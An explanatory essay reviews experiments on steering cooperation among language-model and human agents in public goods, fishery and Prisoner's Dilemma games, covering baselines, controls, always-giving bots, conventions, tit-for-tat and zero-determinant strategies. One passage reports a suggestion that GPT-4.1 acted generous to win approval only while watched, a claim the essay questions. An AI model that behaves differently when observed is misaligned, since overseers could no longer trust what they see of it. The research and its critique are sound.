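*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested four pairs of models. Each pair had an ordinary model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In the public goods game, each of four players either kept 100 points or contributed them all, and contributions were doubled. Each model completed 100 trials, with one game per trial. The table gives the number of trials in which each model cooperated.

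| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash / Flash-Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, though hardly at all for Claude. Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself reason in steps, and its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96% with one step to 33% with fifteen. The effect therefore doesn't depend only on differences between models.

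Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues found a similar split in a longer game (*Corrupted by Reasoning*, 2025). Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6. The researchers counted an agent as a free-rider in any round in which it gave 5 tokens or fewer. The four ordinary models never free-rode. The rate was 69% for o1-mini, 51% for o1-preview and 30% for o3-mini on its high reasoning setting.

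Those figures need some caution because the o1-preview and o3-mini-high results each come from a single run. On its medium setting, o3-mini never free-rode and gave 11 tokens on average. The models are also harder to compare because they often played under different rules. Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with sanctions more than 99% of the time, and o1-mini did so only 28% of the time. Still, o1-mini's written explanations described giving nothing as the way to maximise its own payoff, which is a fair summary of the incentives.

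Newer models may have closed the gap by defecting with or without reasoning. In CoopEval, a 2026 comparison reported by Tewolde, six language models played four social dilemmas. When they played once with no mechanism to support cooperation, they averaged 0.072 on a scale where 0 is the result of universal defection and 1 is the result of cooperation. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the well-known models in the group, sometimes cooperated. But Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river in Guo and colleagues' much longer game, so not all recent models are selfish in every game. The baseline therefore has to come from the same model, prompt and game as the test.

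The baseline also limits what a test can detect. If GPT-4o already cooperates 96% of the time, an ethical agent can raise that by at most 4 percentage points. The group's high cooperation may then look like the result of steering, when its members would have cooperated almost as often without the ethical agent.

A baseline can also end too early. Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent in a fishery with four DeepSeek-V3 agents. It overfished in the first month, the others proposed a limit, and it cut its catch. The fishery survived all 12 months in every run. Groups of only GPT-4o-mini agents had emptied the lake in the first month, so there is no second month to compare with. The proposal may have led the agent to fish less, or any GPT-4o-mini agent might do so after seeing how quickly the stock had fallen. An experimenter could test this by restocking the lake after the first month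 for a group of GPT-4o-mini agents and letting them continue.

### Varying the share, the messages, visibility and horizon

After measuring a baseline, researchers can vary the conditions that might affect the result, preferably one at a time. The most obvious is the share of ethical agents. Curvo and colleagues found that when three DeepSeek-V3 agents shared a fishery with two GPT-4o-mini agents, it lasted the full year in only one of three runs. With two DeepSeek-V3 agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, it collapsed in the first month. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, the necessary share depended on the game and on the ethical agents' motive. In Harvest, one agent in five was enough if it disliked being behind, because it fined agents that took too much. In Cleanup, agents that disliked being ahead had to make up a large part of the group.

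Tracking the target model separately can reveal steering that the group average hides. Li and Shirado mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds and tracked each model separately. If o1 is treated as the target, the groups with two of each model show this effect. GPT-4o started at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%. o1 became more cooperative over the ten rounds, while groups of four o1 agents stayed near 20% throughout. The mixed groups' average still fell from about 57% to below 50%, because GPT-4o's cooperation fell by more than o1's rose.

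A test can also vary whether agents communicate. GovSim agents talk every month, whereas the agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* could influence each other only through their moves and sanctions. Running the same game with and without messages shows how much influence comes from setting a good example and how much from making a good argument. The timing of messages also matters, since GovSim agents first speak after the first harvest, when it may already be too late.

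Visibility determines whether targets can tell who did what. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compared games of Cleanup in which players were identifiable with games in which they were hard to tell apart. Both human groups and groups of trained agents contributed more when players were identifiable. The trained agents had a reward term for keeping up with the group's average contribution, so the result doesn't show that visibility would affect a purely self-interested learner. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues shuffled the agents' labels every round, so a target can see that somebody gave 20 tokens but cannot return the favour to that agent later.

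Finally, researchers can vary the horizon, meaning how long the game lasts and what the agents know about it. Li and Shirado told their models only that future interactions were uncertain, to avoid a burst of defection in the last round. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) shows how large such a burst can be. In its experiment, agents withdrew materials from a shared stock for eight periods. When withdrawals had no lasting consequences for the agents, those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 17.7 units more in the last period than their average in the middle of the game. An average over all eight periods would hide that change, so tests with a known end should report the final round separately.

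### Separating influence from arithmetic

The most basic control is to leave the ethical agents' own actions out of the score. Suppose that ten self-interested agents play a public goods game in which each either gives 10 tokens or gives nothing, the multiplier is 3, and they give 30% of the time. The experimenters replace three of them with agents that always give. If the remaining seven behave exactly as before, the group's rate of giving is

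0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 30% = 51%.

The rate has risen by 21 percentage points without any steering. Now suppose the experimenters observe a rate of 47.5%. The three ethical agents account for 30 points of it, which leaves 17.5 points for the seven targets. The targets' own rate is therefore 17.5/0.7 = 25%, so they have become less cooperative. Experimenters who looked only at the overall rate might still report a large improvement, since 47.5% is well above the original 30%.

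This is not visible in their payoffs either. In the original group, an agent keeps 7 tokens on average and receives 9 from the pool, for a total of 16. In the new group, a target keeps 7.5 and receives 14.25, for a total of 21.75. The measure of steering is the only figure that has fallen, while group cooperation, total welfare and the targets' own earnings have all increased.

In general, if a share s of the group is ethical and cooperates at rate e, and the whole group cooperates at rate G, the targets' rate is

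t = (G − s × e)/(1 − s).

Steering is the difference between t and the targets' rate in the baseline. The baseline group should also have ten members. If the experimenters removed the ethical agents and left seven targets, each contributed token would return 3/7 of a token to its giver instead of 3/10, so targets would lose less by giving, for a reason unrelated to influence.

If the targets' rate instead rises from 30% to 45%, that is steering of some kind, but it could have several causes. The invented figures below show how further controls might distinguish them.

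| Condition | Targets' cooperation |
|---|---|
| Ten targets, no ethical agents | 30% |
| Three ethical agents that act and send messages | 45% |
| The same three, but silent | 38% |
| Three equally capable agents with no ethical objective, also sending messages | 40% |
| After the three ethical agents leave | 33% |
| The same targets in a new game, without ethical agents | 30% |

Silencing the ethical agents cuts the increase from 15 points to 8, so their actions have some effect on their own and their messages add to it. The two effects may not be fully separable, because messages may persuade only when actions back them up.

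The fourth row is the most damaging to the claim that ethics did the steering, because agents with no ethical objective raise the targets' cooperation by 10 points, leaving only 5 of the original 15 to credit to ethics. Something like this may have happened in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues also tested groups of GPT-4o-mini with one extra sentence in the prompt, saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Those groups kept the fish stock from collapsing for all 12 months instead of one. If a single piece of arithmetic is enough, DeepSeek-V3 may have helped its neighbour simply by being better at arithmetic, and a selfish agent that wanted the fish to last could have given the same advice. For a fair comparison, the substitutes need the same underlying model, the same amount of training and the same chance to communicate as the ethical agents.

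The last two rows concern how long the change lasts. A target that goes back to 33% soon after the ethical agents leave was mostly responding to their presence. The change can still be useful if those agents will stay. A change that also appeared in a new game would suggest that the targets had learned something more general. If the target is a language model, the experimenters must decide whether to give it the record of the earlier game, because without that record a model whose weights haven't changed retains nothing from it.

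Such comparisons need more groups than the number of agents suggests. Agents in the same group react to each other, so seven targets don't provide seven independent observations, and Downes and colleagues warn that error estimates calculated agent by agent are too small. The usual correction divides the number of agents by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of agents in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 groups of seven targets and a correlation of 0.5, the 140 targets carry about as much information as 35 independent ones. GovSim runs are expensive, but the three runs per condition that Curvo and colleagues used in their replication can reveal only very large effects.

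### Whether the numbers mean what they seem to

A language model has probably read about the Prisoner's Dilemma many times. If it recognises the game, it may repeat what the textbooks recommend, and a change in its behaviour may show only that the ethical agent's moves prompted it to recall a different textbook strategy. Li and Shirado's other reason for not announcing a repeated game was that the models might know from the literature how to cooperate in one. Renaming the moves or altering the payoffs helps somewhat, but changing the story also affects how the model plays.

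Curvo and colleagues showed how much wording can matter by turning the fishery into a shared house where agents must remove rubbish, while keeping what they describe as the same mathematical structure. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-13B, which had both ruined the fishery in one month, kept the house going for twelve. The agents in the house sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did at the lake, perhaps because people write a lot about sharing chores. But translating the fishery scenario into Japanese made little difference. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise found that o1-mini still defected and Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated when they rewrote their prompt as a story. Wording doesn't always matter, but it can matter more than anything an ethical agent is likely to do, so a claim of steering is more convincing if the effect appears under several wordings.

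Prompts create a related problem. An agent that shares after being told to care about others has only followed an instruction. That is acceptable for the ethical agent, whose job is to behave in a certain way. It is a bigger problem for the targets, because a target that seems to be influenced by a good example may just be following a hint in the rules.

Downes and colleagues take this worry furthest. They argue that language models learn to predict text about people with interests but never acquire interests of their own, so they may reproduce a familiar story about cooperation instead of responding to payoffs. Their experiment involved 540 agents from three model families. In one condition, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, paid 20 per period, and went bankrupt and left the game for good if the reserve ran out. Surviving eight periods required withdrawing an average of (8 ×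 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 units per period. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew only 13.4 on average, and 13 of 60 went bankrupt. Bankruptcy rates across the three families ranged from 22% to 32%.

Downes and colleagues acknowledge that their program contained no social dilemma. It granted every withdrawal in full, and the stock could never collapse, so no agent's choice affected any other agent. Agents that seemed to ignore their own survival for the sake of the group therefore helped no one. This fits the idea that they were following the story in the prompt, but they may also have miscalculated. Two of the three families adjusted their stated plans towards their own survival when the reserve was at stake, so payoffs had some influence.

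The episode also shows why experimenters should check their environment before studying behaviour in it. Hughes and colleagues did this by plotting what one agent earns from cooperating and from defecting for each possible number of other cooperators. The plot confirmed that both their games were social dilemmas. The same plot for Downes and colleagues' program would have shown at once that the others' choices made no difference to an agent's earnings.

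Whether a language model really has interests matters for some conclusions and hardly at all for others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against reading intentions or moral reasoning into what their agents did, and this warning matters to someone who wants to learn about human societies or about future systems trained on their own payoffs. But companies already send language-model agents into shared environments. If such an agent reliably takes fewer fish after an ethical agent speaks to it, more fish remain in the lake whether or not the agent has interests. The effect might not hold when free-riding brings a larger reward. An experimenter can test that by keeping the wording fixed, raising the reward for defecting and seeing whether the targets still follow the ethical agent's lead.

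## Agents that always cooperate

The simplest way for an ethical agent to steer others is to cooperate in every round, whatever they do. Such an unconditional cooperator never withdraws its help or threatens to, so it can influence others only by example.

### What an example could change

Agents that always cooperate can change what others expect from the group. If eight targets in Hu and colleagues' ten-agent game each give half of their holdings, two programs that give everything raise the group's average from 50% to 60%. Conditional cooperators, whose cooperation depends on what others have done, may respond by giving more. The targets may also infer that giving is normal in this group.

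The programs also make giving less risky. An agent that gives all 10 of its tokens ends a single round with 3 if the others keep theirs, but with 9 if two programs give too. An agent that keeps its tokens to avoid ending with almost nothing therefore has less reason to do so. Giving all 10 still leaves an agent 7 tokens worse off than keeping them, so an agent that only wants the most tokens should keep them.

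Imitation could increase or reduce giving, depending on whom agents copy. Agents may copy the program if they imitate whatever is common or conspicuous, but they never will if they imitate whoever earned most, because anyone who keeps their tokens finishes that round 10 tokens ahead of anyone who gives.

Agents that always cooperate can reassure a fearful partner, but they can also invite free-riding, especially when the group needs only a fixed total. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this with five language models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each and may add 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's savings. Five scripted partners that always give 4 reach the target alone in six rounds, so the sixth player does best by giving nothing and keeping all 40 units. None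 of the models did this consistently.

This restraint is weak evidence that a good example influences agents, because the models also kept contributing when their partners gave nothing and the group could not reach the target. In groups of identical copies, four of the five models contributed even when the risk of catastrophe was zero. Telling the agents that only their own cash mattered reduced these pointless contributions for most models. Huynh and colleagues conclude that the models largely follow a default of giving a fair share. Agents with that default are poor substitutes for self-interested agents, which might exploit the same partners.

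### Always-giving programs among language models

Hu and colleagues ran 108 games of ten agents each, using GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Zero, one or two agents in each game were programs that always gave, which they call anchoring agents. After each round, the targets saw either every agent's contribution or only the group's average. They ran three games for each combination of model, number of programs, visibility and announced length. The analysis excluded the programs' own contributions, so it measured only the targets' behavior.

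Without the programs, targets typically began by giving about 55% of their holdings and then gave less each round. The table shows the trends that the researchers' statistical model estimates for its reference condition, which uses DeepSeek-V3.

| Always-giving programs | Change per round | Change from round 1 to round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.1 points | −28 points |
| One | −0.2 points | −2 points |
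| Two | +1.2 points | +11 points |

One program almost completely stopped the decline, and two turned it into a slow rise. This is steering, since the targets' own behaviour changed. The targets responded to the programs, but much less than if they had copied the group. If they had started at 55% and matched the group's average from the previous round each time, two programs would have raised them to about 94% by round ten. The estimated trend takes them to about 66%.

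The models differed even without programs. GPT-4.1 started 12 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, but its contributions fell by 1.4 more points per round. Gemini's trend was 4.4 points per round more positive than DeepSeek's, which implies that its contributions rose slightly with no program present. Hu and colleagues call Gemini the most responsive to social cues, but it may simply be generous, since its contributions seem to rise even without an example to follow.

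Showing individual contributions added 3.1 points per round to the trend, about as much as one program did. Hu and colleagues attribute this to social pressure. Visibility had the opposite effect in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, where ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played a public goods game for 20 rounds. The more of one another's past actions the agents could see, the worse the group tended to do, and it did best when they saw none. Visibility exposes agents to bad examples as well as good ones, and the paper's explanation is that observation spreads whatever behaviour is already common, which in this game was free-riding. The experiments differ in model, payoffs and length, so it is unclear which difference reversed the effect.

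Since holdings carry over between rounds, the programs also make the targets richer, and richer agents may give a larger share. Experimenters could control for this by adding the same number of tokens to the pool without attributing them to any agent. If contributions still rose, wealth would be part of the explanation.

### Whether the targets became less willing to give

Hu and colleagues argue that this rise hides a decline in the targets' willingness to cooperate. Each round, they asked every target to predict the others' average contribution. They then split the target's own contribution into three parts:

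contribution = others' actual average + belief error + strategic deviation.

The belief error is an agent's prediction of the others' average contribution minus their actual average. The strategic deviation is the agent's own contribution minus that prediction. With two programs present, the belief error changed by −0.050 and the strategic deviation by −0.041, as fractions of an agent's holdings. The researchers interpret the first change as pessimism and the second as free-riding by agents that can rely on somebody else to always give.

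There is a problem with this reading, which a short calculation that is not in the paper brings out. The others' average includes the programs. Suppose that eight targets give a share x on average and two programs give 1. From a target's point of view, the nine others give (2 + 7x)/9 on average. The belief error and the strategic deviation together must therefore average

x − (2 + 7x)/9 = −(2/9)(1 − x).

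Without programs, the sum of the two terms always averages zero, because the targets are compared only with each other. Adding two programs makes the sum negative even if every target gives the same as before.

The reported coefficients, −0.050 and −0.041, sum to −0.091, which is what the formula gives when x is about 0.59. That contribution rate is plausible, since targets that started at 55% and gave 1.2 points more each round would average about 60%, for which the formula gives −0.088. The comparison is rough because the two figures are model coefficients for a reference condition and the 55% starting rate is approximate. Still, arithmetic alone could produce a combined drop of this size without any target becoming less willing to give.

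How the drop divides between the two terms depends on what the targets predict. Suppose a target always gives 59% while the other nine average 68%. If it predicts 68%, it has a strategic deviation of −9 points and looks like a free-rider. If it predicts 59%, it looks like a pessimist with a belief error of −9 points, even though it gives the same amount. The targets do appear to have given somewhat less than they expected from others, but a rise in their expectations can produce that gap.

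The averages cannot show whether the targets became less willing to match others. Researchers could test this by comparing targets with the same expectation. If targets that expect 60% from the others give 60% in ordinary groups but only 50% in groups with a program, the program has made them less willing.

Hu and colleagues also counted words in the targets' written reasoning, but this evidence is weak too. Words about risk and fear fell from 0.83 per hundred characters in groups with no program to 0.80 in groups with two. Words about self-interest fell from 1.31 with no program to 1.22 with one, but rose to 1.29 with two. The researchers take this as a sign that the programs relieve targets of worrying about risk, but the differences are very small, though statistically significant.

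### After the programs leave

In round 11, every target played with "9 new strangers" and no programs. It had no record of earlier contributions and kept only its last summary of its beliefs. Targets that had played alongside programs did not give significantly more than those that hadn't. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4.1 of 10 tokens, and the choice of model was a much better predictor of giving than the experience of generosity.

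Hu and colleagues conclude that the targets followed the example without adopting the norm behind it. The test does show that the effect did not carry over to a single round among strangers, but it was a hard test to pass, because generosity in such a round cannot bring cooperation later. A self-interested agent that had correctly learned to give in long-lasting groups would still keep everything in this test.

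GPT-4.1 was an exception when contributions were public and the group contained two programs. Its strategic deviation turned positive, meaning it gave more than it expected the others to give. After playing in that condition, it also gave the strangers more, by an estimated 2.14 tokens. Hu and colleagues call this a chameleon effect. They suggest that GPT-4.1 was acting generous because training had taught it to seek approval, and say that its return to self-interest once nobody was watching confirms this. But their transfer result suggests otherwise, because this was the one condition in which GPT-4.1's extra generosity continued when it was no longer being watched. The result could also be due to chance, given how many combinations they tested and how few games they ran for each.

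### Scripted cooperators among people

Experiments with people have had mixed results. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) arranged 24 players in networks where each had five neighbours and 10 points to divide every round. In some games, a program controlled four of the players and always gave all 10 points. Their human neighbours gave more than people in all-human games. When the program gave nothing instead, the neighbours gave less.

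The researchers then moved the four generous seats into two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two generous neighbours and others had none. People with two generous neighbours gave more than people in all-human games, but less than people with one had given in the earlier layout. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity tempts people to free-ride. But in the earlier layout, nearly everyone's human neighbours also had a generous seat beside them, which may have raised what those neighbours gave. The effect did not spread to people two steps away from the generous seats, who gave slightly less than people in the same positions in all-human games.

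Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, found that a cooperative example alone had even less effect. Groups of 16 people played for 30 rounds. Cooperating cost a player 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. In groups with bots, each person had one bot neighbour. People could occasionally make or break a connection, and some bots gave them extra chances to do this. The table shows the average share of people who cooperated, over eight groups per condition.

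| Condition | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Bots offer random changes of connection | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Bots offer new connections to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Bots offer to cut connections to defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that always cooperated and offered no changes made no material difference to the decline, and neither did bots that copied their neighbour's last move. The bots in the last three rows of the table also always cooperated, so their example cannot explain why one group of 16 ended near 80% and another near 30%. These bots differed in the link changes they offered. Offering defectors a link to a cooperator gave them someone new to exploit, while cutting links to defectors let cooperators form clusters in which cooperating benefited them. The last result held even when people knew which neighbours were bots.

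In a second experiment, a single bot with five connections also raised cooperation among 16 people. The bot first looked for cooperators to connect with, then helped them disconnect from defectors. Once they had no connections to defectors left, it introduced them to other cooperators.

The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) reports the same inconsistency across this research. A few undercover bots that always cooperate can raise cooperation, especially when spread widely through a network, but other widely spread bots of this kind have failed to do so. When people knew that some players were bots but not which ones, cooperation rose slightly among the bots' neighbours, with no significant effect across the whole network.

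### How many agents a network needs

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) studied the number of bots mathematically in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*. In their model, each ordinary agent has k neighbours on a network and either cooperates or defects. Occasionally an agent copies one of its ordinary neighbours, with a slight preference for those that earned more, and very rarely it switches at random. Bots occupy a share p of the positions. They affect their neighbours' payoffs, but in the main version of the model no agent copies them.

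In one game, a player who cooperates gives up c and the partner gains b. Without bots, cooperation wins out over defection only if b/c is greater than k. In the main example, b/c is 3.5 and k is 4, so cooperation narrowly fails.

Bots can reverse that result even if they do nothing. A neutral bot neither gives nor receives anything, so it has the same effect as an empty position. An agent with at least one ordinary neighbour then has 1 + (k − 1)(1 − p) ordinary neighbours on average. With k = 4 and bots in a sixth of the positions (p = 1/6), this is 1 + 3 × 5/6 = 3.5, which is just low enough for cooperation to break even. If the bots reward only cooperators, a share of about 5% is enough.

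Always-cooperating bots do worse than either. The main analysis does not cover them, but its formula can be applied to them. Such a bot gives b to cooperating and defecting neighbours alike, and a cooperating neighbour still gives up c to help it. Defecting therefore keeps its advantage, and b/c must still exceed k however many bots there are. The next table uses Fu and colleagues' formula with their settings of 800 positions, four neighbours each and weak selection.

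| Type of bot | Share needed for cooperation to pass 50% | Cooperation with 45% bots |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | 56% |
| Rewards only cooperators | 5% | 78% |
| Always cooperates | no share is enough | 47% |

With no bots, the formula gives 42%. The always-cooperating bots raise that figure only because they separate ordinary agents from each other, which leaves those agents fewer opportunities to copy successful defectors. Random switching alone would produce 50%.

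The same separation explains the paper's main result, that an intermediate share of bots works best. In the example, the best share is between 40% and 50% for both types analysed. Too few bots leave cooperators exposed to defectors, but too many break up clusters of cooperators and leave defectors with no cooperators nearby to copy, so cooperation drifts back towards 50%. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) reports a similar optimum on networks, but when everyone interacts with everyone, its bots leave the population at full defection.

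This optimum depends on how the agents learn. If targets can copy the bots, always-cooperating bots become examples to follow as well as partners. Fu and colleagues relax the no-copying rule in an extension and also simulate bots driven by language models, including some that always cooperate. They again find a minimum and a best share, and both depend on how strictly the bots respond to defection. Language-model targets like Hu and colleagues' react directly to what a program does, so a large share of programs does not necessarily isolate them. A committed minority may also have more effect if it argues for cooperation as well as practising it. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) describes a model in which 15 well-connected supporters bring a whole network to cooperation by voicing their opinions, but would have no effect if they only cooperated.

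### Why conventions are easier to change

A committed minority is much more likely to succeed when the behaviour it promotes is a convention. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired language-model agents at random and had each choose one of two names. Each agent earned 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they differed. The agents were prompted to maximise their own points and remembered only their last few rounds.

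The researchers began with groups that had already settled on one name, then added committed agents, which always used the other. One name, which they call strong, was easier to establish than the other, even though individual agents showed no significant preference at first. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that overturned each name.

| Model (group size) | To overturn the strong name | To overturn the weak name |
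|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (48) | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (24) | 10 | 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet (24) | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-2-70B (24) | 16 | 11 |

The necessary share of committed agents ranges from 2% to 67%, so there is no universal critical mass here. This range excludes Llama-3.1, which abandoned the weak name without any help. The counts for Llama-3-70B come from only three runs each.

If a partner uses the new name with probability q, choosing the new name earns 100q − 50(1 − q) on average, while choosing the old name earns 100(1 − q) − 50q. The new name is therefore the better choice once q exceeds 1/2. A minority committed to the new name can still start the change because the other agents' memories are short. If a fifth of an agent's partners are committed to the new name, there is about a 6% chance that they made up at least three of its last five. An agent that judges by those five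 rounds will switch, and its later partners will then meet the new name more often.

Suri and Watts point out that in a coordination game, an agent that changes its action gives its neighbours a clear reason to change theirs, and their changes give their own neighbours the same reason. An agent that starts to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma gives its neighbours no such reason, so the change does not spread in this way. The Stag Hunt is more like the naming game, which is why Peysakhovich and Lerer's single prosocial learner could lead its partner to hunt.

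The two cases also differ once the minority has won. After everyone has adopted a new name, the committed agents could leave, and any agent that went back to the old name would lose 150 points in its next round. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, even if everyone had come to cooperate, each agent would still gain by defecting.

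## Reciprocity and other conditional strategies

An agent that always cooperates treats cooperators and defectors alike. In a repeated game, an agent can instead base its cooperation on its partner's past actions, which may make cooperation the better choice even for a self-interested partner.

### How long the game has to last

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the game continues with probability δ after each round, so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

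The harshest conditional strategy, grim trigger, cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects for the rest of the game. A target that always cooperates with it expects 3/(1 − δ) points in total. A target that defects at once gets 5 in that round and at most 1 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2.

An average of two rounds is therefore enough.

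Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Because it forgives, the target has another option besides cooperating or defecting throughout. It can defect, cooperate for one round while tit-for-tat punishes it, and then defect again. This earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − δ²) in total. Cooperating throughout is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²), or δ ≥ 2/3.

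At δ = 0.6, for example, a target expects 7.5 points from always cooperating, 6.5 from always defecting and 7.8 from alternating. Tit-for-tat would not keep this target cooperative. Grim trigger would, but it never recovers from a single mistake.

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium if both players know the number of rounds, but that result assumes both are self-interested. An ethical agent committed to tit-for-tat keeps reciprocating to the end. In a ten-round game, the target's best reply is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, which earns 32 points. Always cooperating earns 30, and so does defecting from the ninth round on. The ethical agent can therefore lose only the final round if the target knows or discovers how it will respond.

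### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes the contest and reanalyses its scores. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, had the highest average score, 504. Axelrod published an analysis and held a second tournament with 63 programs and match lengths unknown to the players, and tit-for-tat won again.

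Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. It was nice, meaning it never defected first; it retaliated; it forgave; and it was clear enough for the other side to understand. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, add that it was not envious, since it didn't try to outscore its opponent. It can't outscore an opponent, because it defects only after the opponent has, so it won both tournaments without finishing ahead in a single match.

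The scores from the first tournament also show which opponents tit-for-tat could influence. Seven of the 15 programs, including the random one, were not nice. Two of these, Downing and Graaskamp, must have cooperated with tit-for-tat almost throughout, because both sides scored 597 in each pairing. They cooperated much less with most of the other seven nice programs, six of which scored between 158 and 309 against Downing, while all seven scored between 307 and 433 against Graaskamp. Tit-for-tat did poorly against the remaining five programs that were not nice, scoring from 225 to 441.

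Axelrod called Downing and Graaskamp "kingmakers" because they largely determined how the nice programs ranked. Amnon Rapoport and colleagues (not Anatol Rapoport, who submitted tit-for-tat) object that a strategy's rank then depends on which other programs happened to enter. This is a strong objection to calling tit-for-tat the best strategy in general, but it matters less for steering, where the question is which targets respond to retaliation, and two of the seven targets here did.

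Tit-for-tat's success also depended on the tournament format. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent the group winners to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30%. When they ranked the programs by matches won instead of points, tit-for-tat came last. But an ethical agent has little reason to care about that ranking, since it rewards outscoring the partner rather than doing well together.

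### Errors and unfamiliar opponents

Knight and colleagues got the surviving code from the second tournament running again and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repeats, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The programs cooperated 75% of the time on average. Many entrants had read about the first tournament and wrote programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated with it.

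Tit-for-tat does less well when moves sometimes go wrong. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another error occurs. Over a long enough game, such a pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four outcomes and averages 2.25 points per round instead of 3, however rare the errors are. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves, average cooperation fell to 65%. Borufsen's program, which is similar to tit-for-tat but has ways to escape a run of retaliation, finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat.

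Generous tit-for-tat deals with errors by sometimes ignoring a defection. The limit on its generosity follows from the same kind of calculation as before. If it forgives with probability g, a target that defects once gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − g. Defecting doesn't pay if

3δ(1 − g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ).

With δ = 2/3, the agent cannot forgive any defections, while in a very long game it can forgive up to a third of them. If two agents both forgive at that rate, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes.

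Tit-for-tat also does worse in a more varied field. When Knight and colleagues combined the original entries with 209 newer strategies, none of the originals finished higher than 16th. Researchers had trained most of the leading strategies by computer, and these seemed to benefit from exploiting weaker opponents. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repeats of a tournament with 176 strategies. But an ethical agent can accept a lower rank if its partners cooperate more.

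### Strategies that fix the terms

Tit-for-tat makes the two players' average scores equal in a long game. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that it belongs to a larger family, which they called zero-determinant strategies. With one of these, a player X can enforce a linear relation between its own average score and that of its opponent Y, whatever Y does:

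α s_X + β s_Y + γ = 0.

X needs to remember only the previous round. Its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, one for each outcome of that round, with X's own move written first. Press and Dyson's proof uses determinants, but there is a shorter way to see why it works. Let v_CC, v_CD, v_DC and v_DD be the shares of rounds that end in each outcome. X's rate of cooperation is v_CC + v_CD. It is also the average of the four probabilities, weighted by those shares, because the probabilities decide X's next move. Subtracting one expression from the other gives

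(p_CC − 1)v_CC + (p_CD − 1)v_CD + p_DC v_DC + p_DD v_DD = 0.

This holds for any opponent. If X chooses its probabilities so that the coefficient for each outcome is proportional to α times X's payoff in that outcome, plus β times Y's payoff, plus γ, the equation becomes the relation above.

An extortionate strategy uses this control to claim a larger share of everything above the mutual-defection payoff of 1:

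s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1), with χ > 1.

For an extortion factor χ of 3, Press and Dyson give the cooperation probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. If Y always cooperates, X switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. Y then averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 points per round, and X averages (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11 = 3.73. If Y always defects, both end up with 1 point per round. Y therefore does best by cooperating fully, even though most of the benefit goes to X.

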